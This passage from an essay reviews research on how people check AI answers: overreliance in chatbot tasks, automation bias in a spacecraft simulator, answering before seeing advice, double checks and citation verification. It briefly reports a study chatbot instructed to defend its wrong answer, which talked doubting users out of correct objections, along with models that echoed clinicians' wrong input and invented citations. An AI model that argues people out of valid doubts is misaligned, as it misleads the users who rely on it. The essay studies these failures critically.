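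It also matters whether people paste text into the chatbot or out of it. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks, 29 of the 64 chatbot users pasted some of the task's wording into the chatbot. They finished about 59 seconds faster on average than the other chatbot users, with no significant difference in accuracy. Pasting saves typing in either direction, but people who paste an answer out of the chatbot may also skip reading it.

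In the quiz, high scorers went back to the chatbot's answer for each item they ranked, switching between the two pages three or four times in ten seconds. Low scorers scrolled through the answer once, then returned to the task page and made several choices in a row. One low scorer asked the chatbot about conditions on the moon and how to use each item, then ranked the items alone. Several high scorers said they asked the chatbot for the full ranking and entered it mostly unchanged.

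An earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues had a similar result. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, people doing a spatial reasoning task agreed with an AI's recommendation more when they spent a larger share of their gaze on it. But anyone copying a list of 15 items has to keep looking back at it, so people may look more because they have already decided to trust the list.

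High and low scorers edited the article summaries differently. High scorers scrolled quickly while moving the cursor, then copied or pasted a long block of text, as if they only needed to find the top of the article or the answer box. One wrote that "after a rough review", the chatbot's summary was "basically consistent with the article". Low scorers moved to a particular spot, clicked, typed, deleted and moved on. Some had written most of the summary themselves and borrowed a few of the chatbot's sentences.

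Frequent pasting, constant returning and coarse editing are partly just what transferring an AI's answer into one's own work looks like. These patterns could help a supervisor or software spot someone who is likely to have let errors through, but they are much less useful for explaining why that person didn't notice anything wrong.

### Reading first, and doubting without result

Some participants spent time at the start only scrolling and pausing on the task page, before copying anything. This typically happened about 16 or 17 seconds into both the summary and trip-planning tasks, and it appeared again at nearly three minutes in the summary task. It never appeared in a cluster with high overreliance scores. In the summary task, shorter stretches also appeared in clusters with unremarkable scores, but stretches of 40 to 50 seconds appeared only in clusters with low scores.

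This might help in the summary task because the article was the only evidence against the chatbot's altered facts, and a person who had read it knew what it said about sneezing. That can't explain the trip plan, because the instructions don't give the price of a museum ticket in Copenhagen. Liu and colleagues suggest that early readers formed their own idea of the answer before they saw the chatbot's. Some participants' comments support this. One had "a rough outline in my mind", and another imagined travelling to Copenhagen. It may also be that conscientious people tend both to read instructions and to check prices, without one habit causing the other.

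In the remaining and most discouraging pattern, nine people in the quiz paused for a long time on the task page, then went to the chatbot and typed, deleted and retyped a message. Their messages included sensible objections, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They had noticed that something was off, but this behaviour appeared only in clusters with high overreliance scores. One participant described discussing the disagreement with the chatbot and wrote that "it convinced me".

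Liu and colleagues suggest that these people sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. That seems unfair, because the quiz was meant to rest on common sense and its rules excluded outside information. The doubters could only trust their own judgement or ask the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its ranking. A chatbot free to admit its mistakes might have conceded the point about the air. Still, the pattern shows that people can have a doubt, and even voice it, without catching the error.

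None of the five patterns involves looking up a fact, although the researchers designed the trip-planning task around facts that people could look up. The study therefore describes how people handled the chatbot's text but provides little evidence about how well outside checks work.

### How much weight the five patterns can bear

The patterns come from small groups. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 people for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip plan. The cluster of people who kept returning to the chatbot had seven participants, and the contrasting cluster had 17. Liu and colleagues also report some counts inconsistently. They give 36 participants for the copy-paste pattern in their text but 32 in their summary table. For the editing pattern they give 36 and 34, and for early reading in the trip task, 11 and 13. These differences are too small to reverse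 a finding, but they make the exact numbers hard to rely on.

The overlapping windows are a more serious problem. A 15-minute task yields nearly 900 ten-second windows per person, each sharing nine seconds with the next, so seven people can fill a cluster with hundreds of windows. Differences will reach statistical significance too easily if a test treats these windows as separate observations, and the paper describes no adjustment for this.

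Most participants were of student age, and GPT-4 was an old model by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. The model's age probably matters less here than in other studies, because the researchers chose the errors themselves. The time limit may matter more. People who can't finish a task without help in 15 minutes have a good reason to paste the AI's answer and move on, and they might behave differently with more time.

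Liu and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. They note that being tired of the task, not knowing the subject or not knowing that chatbots make things up could each produce the same clicks. They also had too little data to build a model that predicts who will miss an error. Finding out whether the behaviours themselves make the difference would require experiments that change only the behaviour.

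The participants' comments contain one hint that these habits are not fixed traits. Participant 2148 had the article to check against when writing the summary, and scored low after adjusting the chatbot's text "based on my own understanding of the article". The same participant scored high on the quiz after keeping most of the chatbot's ranking. Participant 2056 scored high on both tasks.

### What a check looks like from the inside

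Liu and colleagues had to infer what people read from how they scrolled. The spacecraft simulation in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment partly solves this problem because its log records each system reading that a student opens. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes that experiment more fully, along with another one.

The simulated life-support system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within safe limits. Occasionally there is a fault, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. A red alarm comes on, the aid displays a diagnosis, and the operator decides which repair to order. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays on and the fault remains.

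Clicking on a tank, flow meter or history graph shows its reading for ten seconds. Each fault produces a distinct pattern of readings, and two to four readings are usually enough to confirm or rule out a diagnosis. For the hardest faults, the person must also intervene in the system and watch what happens. The researchers worked out in advance which readings each fault required, and the log also recorded how long a person spent on each.

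The participants had to divide their attention between the main task and two side jobs, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking a "communication link" icon that appeared about twice a minute. They were engineering students who had trained for several hours and passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

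In the first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. After about two hours of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 accepted it. The evidence was not especially hard to interpret, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check. As a group, the 18 had opened about the same share of the necessary readings as the students who caught the error.

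Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Both groups had spent about the same time per reading during the two hours of correct diagnoses, so the students who caught the error probably slowed down because they had noticed something odd. Telling people to spend longer on every reading might therefore achieve little.

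### Three routes to a miss

The second experiment, with 88 students, investigated why those complete checks had failed to catch the error. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The student then had to state what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers compared these answers with the log and sorted the 11 students who had followed the aid into three groups.

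| How the student came to accept the wrong diagnosis | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the readings needed to test it | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, knew that they contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway | 1 |

The most familiar cause of a commission error is not checking, which in this experiment includes opening some of the readings but stopping too soon. The first experiment suggests that people skip steps mainly when checking is laborious. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough, but completed 91.1% of the necessary steps for the most complex faults. Students using the most automated version of the aid, which carried out repairs by itself, were especially likely to skip the extra interventions that the hardest faults required.

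Manzey and colleagues call the second route "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of the four students reported that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right. They had opened the reading, which showed a much lower flow. The fourth had opened two readings but could not recall how they related. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

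Opening the reading did not protect these students. Manzey and colleagues think they kept checking as their training required but stopped paying attention to the results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey wrote with Parasuraman, similarly treats both failures to monitor a machine and undue trust in its advice as largely problems of attention. But the students were questioned after they had committed to a diagnosis, so some may instead have seen the low reading, not realized it was important, and later remembered the value that matched their decision.

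Discounting the evidence was the least common way to go wrong. Only one student did this, knowing that the readings contradicted the aid but unable to give a clear reason for siding with the aid. Nearly everyone who went wrong in this experiment never weighed the readings against the aid, although automation bias might seem to predict many cases in which people weigh the two and trust the wrong one.

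People may discount evidence more often with chatbots than they did in the simulator, because a chatbot can respond when they question it. The life-support aid only displayed a diagnosis, while the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' quiz had a reply for each objection. The nine people who paused and then questioned that chatbot look more like the student who discounted the evidence than like the other ten. However, nobody has yet sorted chatbot users' misses in the same way.

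Eleven people are too few to estimate the proportions precisely. Half of the 88 students had also seen the aid fail once at the start of the session, and only two of the 11 came from that half, which is relevant to whether people can learn to check. But the basic finding appears in both experiments. Across the two, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it.

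### Why counting checks is not enough

Opening the evidence improves people's odds of catching an error but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that advises on prescriptions, cites research in which people who verified more, for example by viewing drug references, made fewer commission errors (following wrong advice). It also cites cases in which people followed the software even though they had opened enough information to see that it was wrong. A log of opened pages might therefore overstate how much checking helped.

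In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to judge whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person saw 24 X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI, and the advice was wrong on six. The software recorded a check when someone zoomed in or inspected part of the image. Half of the participants could also open a card that suggested where to look, and opening it counted as a check too.

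Han and colleagues report percentages for each half. Converting these to counts and adding them gives the following totals for the 336 judgements in which the advice was wrong.

| | Accepted the wrong advice | Rejected it | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded check | 40 | 71 | 64% |
| No recorded check | 115 | 110 | 49% |

Since there were only two possible answers, a person tossing a coin would have rejected half of the wrong advice. People who made no recorded check did about that well. Those who checked did better, but still accepted more than a third of the wrong advice they examined. The 15-point difference may overstate what the checks achieved, because a reader who already suspects the advice is more likely to zoom in. The X-ray was also on the screen throughout, so some people with no recorded check may still have studied it closely.

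Eye tracking can record some of the behavior that clicks miss. Han and colleagues' participants looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often when the advice was wrong, which would fit with many of them sensing a conflict. But the researchers caution that these eye movements could also reflect uncertainty or a confusing screen, and don't prove that anyone understood the image. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 comparative studies, likewise does not count longer viewing as comprehension without other evidence.

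Clicking through the readings inattentively takes almost as long as reading them properly, but it finds far fewer errors. It can also create a false sense of safety, because the person and anyone who later inspects the log will believe that someone verified the answer.

The questions that Manzey and colleagues asked their students are a better test of checking than the number of clicks. An editor who wants to know whether a colleague has checked an AI-written summary could likewise ask what the original article says on a particular point. A record that the colleague opened the article would not show whether they had checked the summary against it.

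## Does working out your own answer first help?

Some students in the life-support simulator opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The argument for independent re-derivation, or working out your own answer, is that you have to use the evidence to do it, so it is harder to look at the evidence and then ignore it. In experiments, people who answer first tend to be better at resisting wrong advice. But they may also keep their own wrong answers when the advice is right, so their overall accuracy is often no higher.

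### One dose, three checks

Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram. The syrup holds 250 mg in 5 ml. A nurse asks an AI how much to give, and it answers 10.8 ml. The correct calculation is:

dose = 18 kg × 15 mg/kg = 270 mg

strength = 250 mg ÷ 5 ml = 50 mg/ml

volume = 270 mg ÷ 50 mg/ml = 5.4 ml

The AI wrongly assumed a strength of 25 mg/ml (125 mg in 5 ml), so the child would get 540 mg, twice the right dose.

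A nurse who works out the answer independently reads the weight, the prescription and the label, gets 5.4 ml, and sees that this doesn't match the AI's volume. The nurse can then tell that the AI made a mistake without knowing where it went wrong.

Retracing the AI's steps is different from working out your own answer, and it can easily miss the mistake here. The AI calculates that 18 × 15 is 270 and that 270 ÷ 25 is 10.8, and both calculations are correct. The mistake is in the 25, which the nurse will notice only by comparing it with the bottle. Retracing helps catch bad arithmetic, but someone who only checks whether each step follows from the one before can miss a wrong starting number.

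The nurse could also just judge whether 10.8 ml looks right. It is about two teaspoons, an ordinary amount of syrup to give a child. A nurse who gives this medicine every day might remember that children of this size usually get about one teaspoon, but most people would have no reason to question the dose. A misplaced decimal point that produced 54 ml would be much easier to spot.

Working out your own answer can also miss errors in the information you and the AI both start from. If a colleague wrote the wrong weight on the chart, the nurse and the AI may both use 18 kg and agree on the wrong dose. The check also stops being independent if the nurse takes anything from the AI's answer. After reading "at 25 mg/ml, give 10.8 ml", the nurse may type 25 into a calculator and get 10.8, which feels like a fresh calculation but only repeats the AI's. This is easier to avoid if the nurse hasn't seen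 the AI's answer yet.

A rough estimate is sometimes enough for the check. The dose is a bit under 300 mg and the syrup has 250 mg in 5 ml, so the answer must be a little over 5 ml. That estimate takes a few seconds and rules out 10.8 ml.

### Answering before the AI does

The clearest test with planted errors is Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomly split 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university into three equal groups. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Each of the 12 items described a classroom and asked for a teaching plan and the reason for it.

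Half of the recommendations matched the answers of an expert panel and half contained a planted error. In one item, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The planted error was to treat the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

When the recommendation was misleading, people who had answered first had 1.91 times the odds of a right final answer (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). That would raise a group from 50% right to about 66%. People who had answered first were also much less likely to copy the misleading recommendation in full. When the recommendation was good, their odds of being right were 0.82 times those of people who hadn't answered first. This could be chance (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop in accuracy.

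The possible loss on good advice matters because Yan's AI was wrong half the time, and most AI used at work is right much more often. Suppose people who see the AI's advice first get half the items right, whether the advice is good or misleading. If Yan's odds ratios are accurate, answering first would then raise accuracy by about 16 percentage points on items with misleading advice and lower it by about 5 on items with good advice. It would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about a quarter of the items. With a more accurate AI, people who answered first would still catch more of its errors, but the loss on good advice could outweigh that gain unless those errors were especially serious.

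Specialists show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the image, and eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing it. On findings experts seldom dispute, the radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

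The radiologists who answered first changed only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. If they did catch more errors, they probably did so by mostly ignoring the advice rather than by weighing it better. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a summary of research on the order of answering, reports that experts who answer first are less likely to use AI advice even when the AI is more accurate than they are. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment on predicting risk and concluded that deciding first can bring how much people rely on an AI closer to the right level, but doesn't necessarily help them tell when the AI's judgment is better than their own.

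People can sometimes tell right advice from wrong, though. In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted the answer they had already given. They kept their own answer 84% of the time when the advice was wrong and 41% of the time when it was right. That gives a d′ of about 1.2 by the sensitivity formula introduced earlier, compared with roughly 0.4 for the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. The tasks differ, so the way the advice was shown may not explain the gap. Overall performance was also no better than when people saw the advice in the usual way.

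### Why overall accuracy barely moves

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), a team led from Columbia University, found that whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer affected how much they deferred to it but not how often they were right. They asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. The lay people only had to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole, while the doctors had to name the disease.

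Everyone judged 12 images twice. The human-first groups answered alone, then again with the AI's suggestion. The AI-first groups answered with the suggestion in view, then again after it had disappeared. In the second round, accuracy differed between the two orders by half a percentage point for lay people and two points for doctors, both well within what chance could produce.

Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Seeing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, though this could be due to chance. The largest increase among doctors was 19.0 points, when the suggestion came with a fluent written explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study after *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, describes this as a weak point in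 doctors' resistance to bad advice.

I don't put much weight on the 19-point increase. The researchers divided the doctors among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to roughly four people. The "deferential" label also includes doctors who don't know the answer. Working alone, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a doctor would get both of any two images wrong about 78% of the time, even without an AI to mislead them.

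The AI was right on about four images in five here. Gains on those images can offset the losses from deferring to it on the rest, as with the assisted raters in Shi and colleagues' data.

In a trial of hospital doctors, the group that saw the AI's answers first did at least as well as the group that answered first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases to work through in an hour (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Of these doctors, 27 were chosen at random to see the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

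The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out where the two differed. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
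| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two groups of doctors could be due to chance, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

Like other overall scores, these are weak evidence of how well doctors catch mistakes, because relying on an AI that outscores unaided doctors by 12 points is a good way to score high. In the answer-first group, seeing the AI's response raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, which shows that a doctor can have a better answer and then give it up.

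People sometimes give up their first answers after seeing an AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed a fracture or other problem. Everyone gave an answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and then saw its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. After seeing its diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, and qualified radiographers 19.3%.

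When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%. This is a net change, so some students may have switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and we can't tell how many did the reverse. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the first figure is based on individual images and the second on whole examinations. Everyone in the study answered first, so it can't show whether the students would have done worse if they had seen the AI's diagnosis at the start. It does show that committing to an answer isn't enough to make people stick to it.

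### Don't show the AI your answer

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered first gave the AI their answers before asking for its opinion, a problem the nurse with the syrup doesn't have. The researchers compared the doctors' and the AI's lists in a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% where the AI had. The AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's input, but it didn't reliably do so.

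The sample is small (14 cases against one), and the researchers chose this comparison after the trial. But a larger experiment had a similar result. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published case records. They ran each case alone, then with reasoning from a fictional clinician whose list of possible diagnoses left out the right one. Adding that reasoning reduced how often the models included the right diagnosis by 5.4 points on average.

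The drop was 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its step-by-step reasoning turned off and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Newer models may be less easily swayed, though most of those tested still did significantly worse.

Good clinical reasoning helped the models, which included the right diagnosis 20.4 points more often when they could see an expert's list. But that list contained the right diagnosis, so some of the improvement must be copying. If an AI repeats your diagnosis because you supplied it, its agreement looks like confirmation from a second expert but gives you no new evidence, even when the diagnosis is right.

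An easy remedy is to write your answer where the AI can't see it, give the AI only the case, and then compare the two answers. Some doctors in Everett and colleagues' answer-first group mistakenly pasted in only the case, and they probably got a more independent opinion than those who followed the instructions. If the AI has to see your reasoning, it may help to say that you're unsure of it. In Lopez and colleagues' tests on three of the models, prompts that signalled the clinician's uncertainty recovered the accuracy lost to bad reasoning.

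### What nurses' double checks add

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In an independent double check, each nurse works from the original order without hearing what the other found. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that can influence the second, for instance by holding up a syringe and saying "10.8 ml of this, right?"

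When nurses double-check medication, their checks are nearly always primed rather than independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses did more than 90% of the double checks they were supposed to do, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. The primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Ward data of this kind include too few independent checks to show whether independence would have helped.

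*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested this question directly. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, with errors planted among the medicines they had to give. Each pair did some single checks and some independent double checks.

| | Errors caught, single check | Errors caught, independent double check |
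|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Independent checking helped overall, but only experienced nurses benefited. Detection fell among newer nurses, though the fall could be chance. But newer nurses showed signs of social loafing, which means putting in less effort because someone else is checking too. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

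If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors and the misses are independent, both nurses will miss the same error about 11% of the time (0.337 × 0.337), so a pair should catch about 89%. The pairs actually caught 77.7%. Loafing probably explains some of the shortfall, and some errors are probably hard for everyone to catch.

The nurses were checking each other, not an AI, but the comparison is useful because seeing an AI's answer primes the reader too. The review advises the second nurse to work out the dose from the original order, compare it with what the first nurse prepared, and only then look at the first nurse's checking. This advice carries over well to checking an AI. Social loafing may also carry over, if people check less carefully because they think the AI has already done the work.

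### When the two answers disagree, or agree and are wrong

When two answers differ, comparing them shows that someone has made a mistake, but not who. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before hospitals adopt an AI, they measure how often clinicians and the AI go wrong on the same cases. Clinicians would record their own diagnoses, the AI would work on the same cases, and evaluators would score both against a reference answer. The paper illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 cases.

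| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The AI is wrong in 7.5% of these cases. The clinician has the right answer in four-fifths of those, so these errors will show up as disagreements. Some of the rest will too, because the clinician and the AI can give different wrong answers, and an error stays completely hidden only when both give the same one.

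But the clinician is wrong and the AI right in 8.0% of cases, compared with 6.0% where the clinician is right and the AI wrong. A clinician who always sides with their own answer would catch 80% of the AI's errors but correct none of their own. When the answers differ, it makes sense to recheck the evidence, as the nurse would by rereading the label. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending such cases to a second clinician who hasn't seen either answer.

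The table also shows how to tell whether errors overlap. If the clinician's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or about 0.7%, of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues cite a real precedent from software engineering, in which researchers ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than chance would predict. An analysis published the year before had explained that this should happen because some inputs are harder than others.

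Hard medical cases seem to work the same way. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested five AI systems and eight doctors on 150 simulated consultations. All five AI systems missed the main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every doctor who saw the case missed it too. Only one or two doctors saw each case, and doctors missed 43% of diagnoses overall, so I'd expect this to happen in about two or three of eight typical cases.

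Most of the researchers work for the company that sells one of the AI systems, though that has no obvious bearing on this overlap. A bigger concern is that the cases were synthetic, so when everyone appears to miss a diagnosis, the answer key may be wrong. Either way, eight cases can show that shared errors happen but not how common they are.

Working out your own answer also tells you little if you can't do the task. In Xu and colleagues' study, doctors working alone named the right skin disease first only 11.5% of the time. A doctor with that success rate will disagree with nearly every wrong suggestion, but also with almost nine in ten of the right ones, so disagreement is no reason to suspect the AI. Someone in that position needs evidence they can judge, such as a test result or a specialist's opinion.

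### What it costs

Answering first doesn't always take longer. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they answered first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, answering first added about a minute to a ten-minute case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was a minute and a half once the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. The doctors in both studies were going to study the case anyway, whereas the independent double check took up a second nurse's attention and added about five minutes per set of medicines.

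For many AI tasks, such as drafting a long report, working out the answer yourself would mean doing the whole job again. The rule of thumb for when to check then supports working out only the parts where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as the total in a budget or the dose in a letter.

Time pressure may also weaken the effect of forming your own opinion first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and it had more influence under time pressure. About 7% of the time, wrong advice led experts to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were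 larger. The experts could have forgotten their first estimates after two weeks, so people who have just written down their own answer may be more likely to stick to it.

Some claims can't be checked by working out the answer yourself. A lawyer can work out whether an argument makes sense, but has to look up whether the judgment it cites exists.

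## Does opening the sources catch errors?

In experiments, people who open the source behind a claim catch more errors than people who don't, but they still miss many. A lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a cited judgment exists, but a real judgment may still not support the argument. Some errors can't be caught this way because there is no source to look up.

### Three questions about a citation

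Suppose a head teacher asks an AI for a briefing on starting the school day half an hour later. One line reads "Later starts raised exam results" and cites a journal article. The head teacher can ask three questions about that line, each taking longer to answer than the last.

To check that the source exists, the head pastes its title into a search engine and finds the article, with the same authors and journal as in the briefing. This takes half a minute.

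*Does it support the claim?* The head opens the article and learns that pupils slept 40 minutes longer, but that the researchers never collected exam results. The citation is real, but it doesn't support the claim. This check takes about five minutes.

*Does the claim keep its context?* Suppose the line had instead read "Later starts gave pupils 40 more minutes of sleep". The article does contain that figure, but only for the first two weeks of the trial. By the end of term, the gain had shrunk to five minutes. The head would have to keep reading after finding the number to learn this.

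Checking a summary's citations won't reveal what the summary leaves out. Suppose a head teacher is given an AI-written briefing on a trial, and it omits that a third of the pupils gave up after-school sport. Everything in the briefing could still be accurate and correctly cited. To catch the omission, the head would have to read the whole article and ask what else belonged in the briefing.

Omissions are hard for machines to find too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best AI reviewer caught 71 of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions.

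The easiest thing to check about a source is whether it exists, yet authors and reviewers often fail to do so. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper published in 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated about 146,000 invented citations in 2025 preprints and journals. Lawyers have also cited invented court cases in their filings. These counts cover only the invented citations that got through. Nobody knows how many others authors deleted before submitting, so the counts can't give a catch rate.

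A quick check that a source exists can also lead someone to accept a fake reference or reject a real one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. One gave a real paper's title, venue and permanent link but listed prominent scholars who hadn't written it. Anyone who clicked the link would have found a real publication and noticed the error only by comparing the names.

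People can also make the opposite mistake and call a real reference invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its authors' earlier claim that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced. Their software had read the references from PDF files, which garbles some of them. When a search finds nothing, it is worth searching again by hand before concluding that the AI invented the reference.

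### How fact-checkers read

A source can exist and support a claim but still not deserve much trust. Professional fact-checkers deal with this by lateral reading, which means leaving a page to read about it elsewhere instead of judging it by its own contents. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten fact-checkers with ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants worked on live websites, could open any other page, and thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens.

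In one task, participants had up to five minutes each for two articles on bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on particular groups of pupils.

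Another task used an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site's "About" page credits a nonprofit research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs both the site and the institute. After five minutes, the researchers told anyone who hadn't found the institute that someone else was paying for the site, and gave them three more minutes. In the last task, participants had to find out who paid the legal costs of nine pupils in a California lawsuit over teachers' job security.

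| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's article* | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Score for judging the College (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score on the wage site, before the hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced the wage site to the lobbying firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to trace it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
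| Average time to name the lawsuit's backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Score on the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

*Two historians and nine students never left it.

Every fact-checker rated the Academy as the more reliable source. Five historians wavered between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name. When he came back 80 seconds later, he knew about the split and recognised that "no group should be singled out" referred to gay pupils, among others.

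Most of the historians read the article closely instead, as they had been trained to do. They noticed its official-looking logo, its abstract and its medical author. Seven of the ten commented on the reference list, mostly as a reason to trust the article. Six of its ten references were to journals, but the others included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same worry about chatbots, whose links can help people who click them but may be taken as a sign of credibility by people who don't.

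The College also gives a real example of lost context. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, complained that the College had "pulled language out of context" from his book. A reader who searched the book for the quotation could have found the words and concluded that the College had used them fairly.

Fact-checkers weren't always faster than students, who finished the lawsuit task first. But many of the students took the backer's name from a partisan site and stopped. One student found it in 34 seconds on a site a teachers' union had created. A fact-checker took 50 seconds because she read the search results before clicking any, found the name on Wikipedia, and then confirmed it in a second, better source, the *Washington Post*.

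This is the clearest case of a checking habit that separates experts from other educated people, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the habit itself. Fact-checkers also knew more about who runs which website and were better at searching. One historian tried to read laterally, but her search terms were so broad that she got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Wineburg and McGrew also built two of the three tasks around organisations that were not what they seemed, which favoured anyone in the habit of asking who was behind a page.

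Two of the historians left the pages as quickly as the fact-checkers did, and they judged the pages much better than the other historians. This hints that the habit helps regardless of profession, but two people are too few to confirm it. A better test would be to teach lateral reading to some people and not others.

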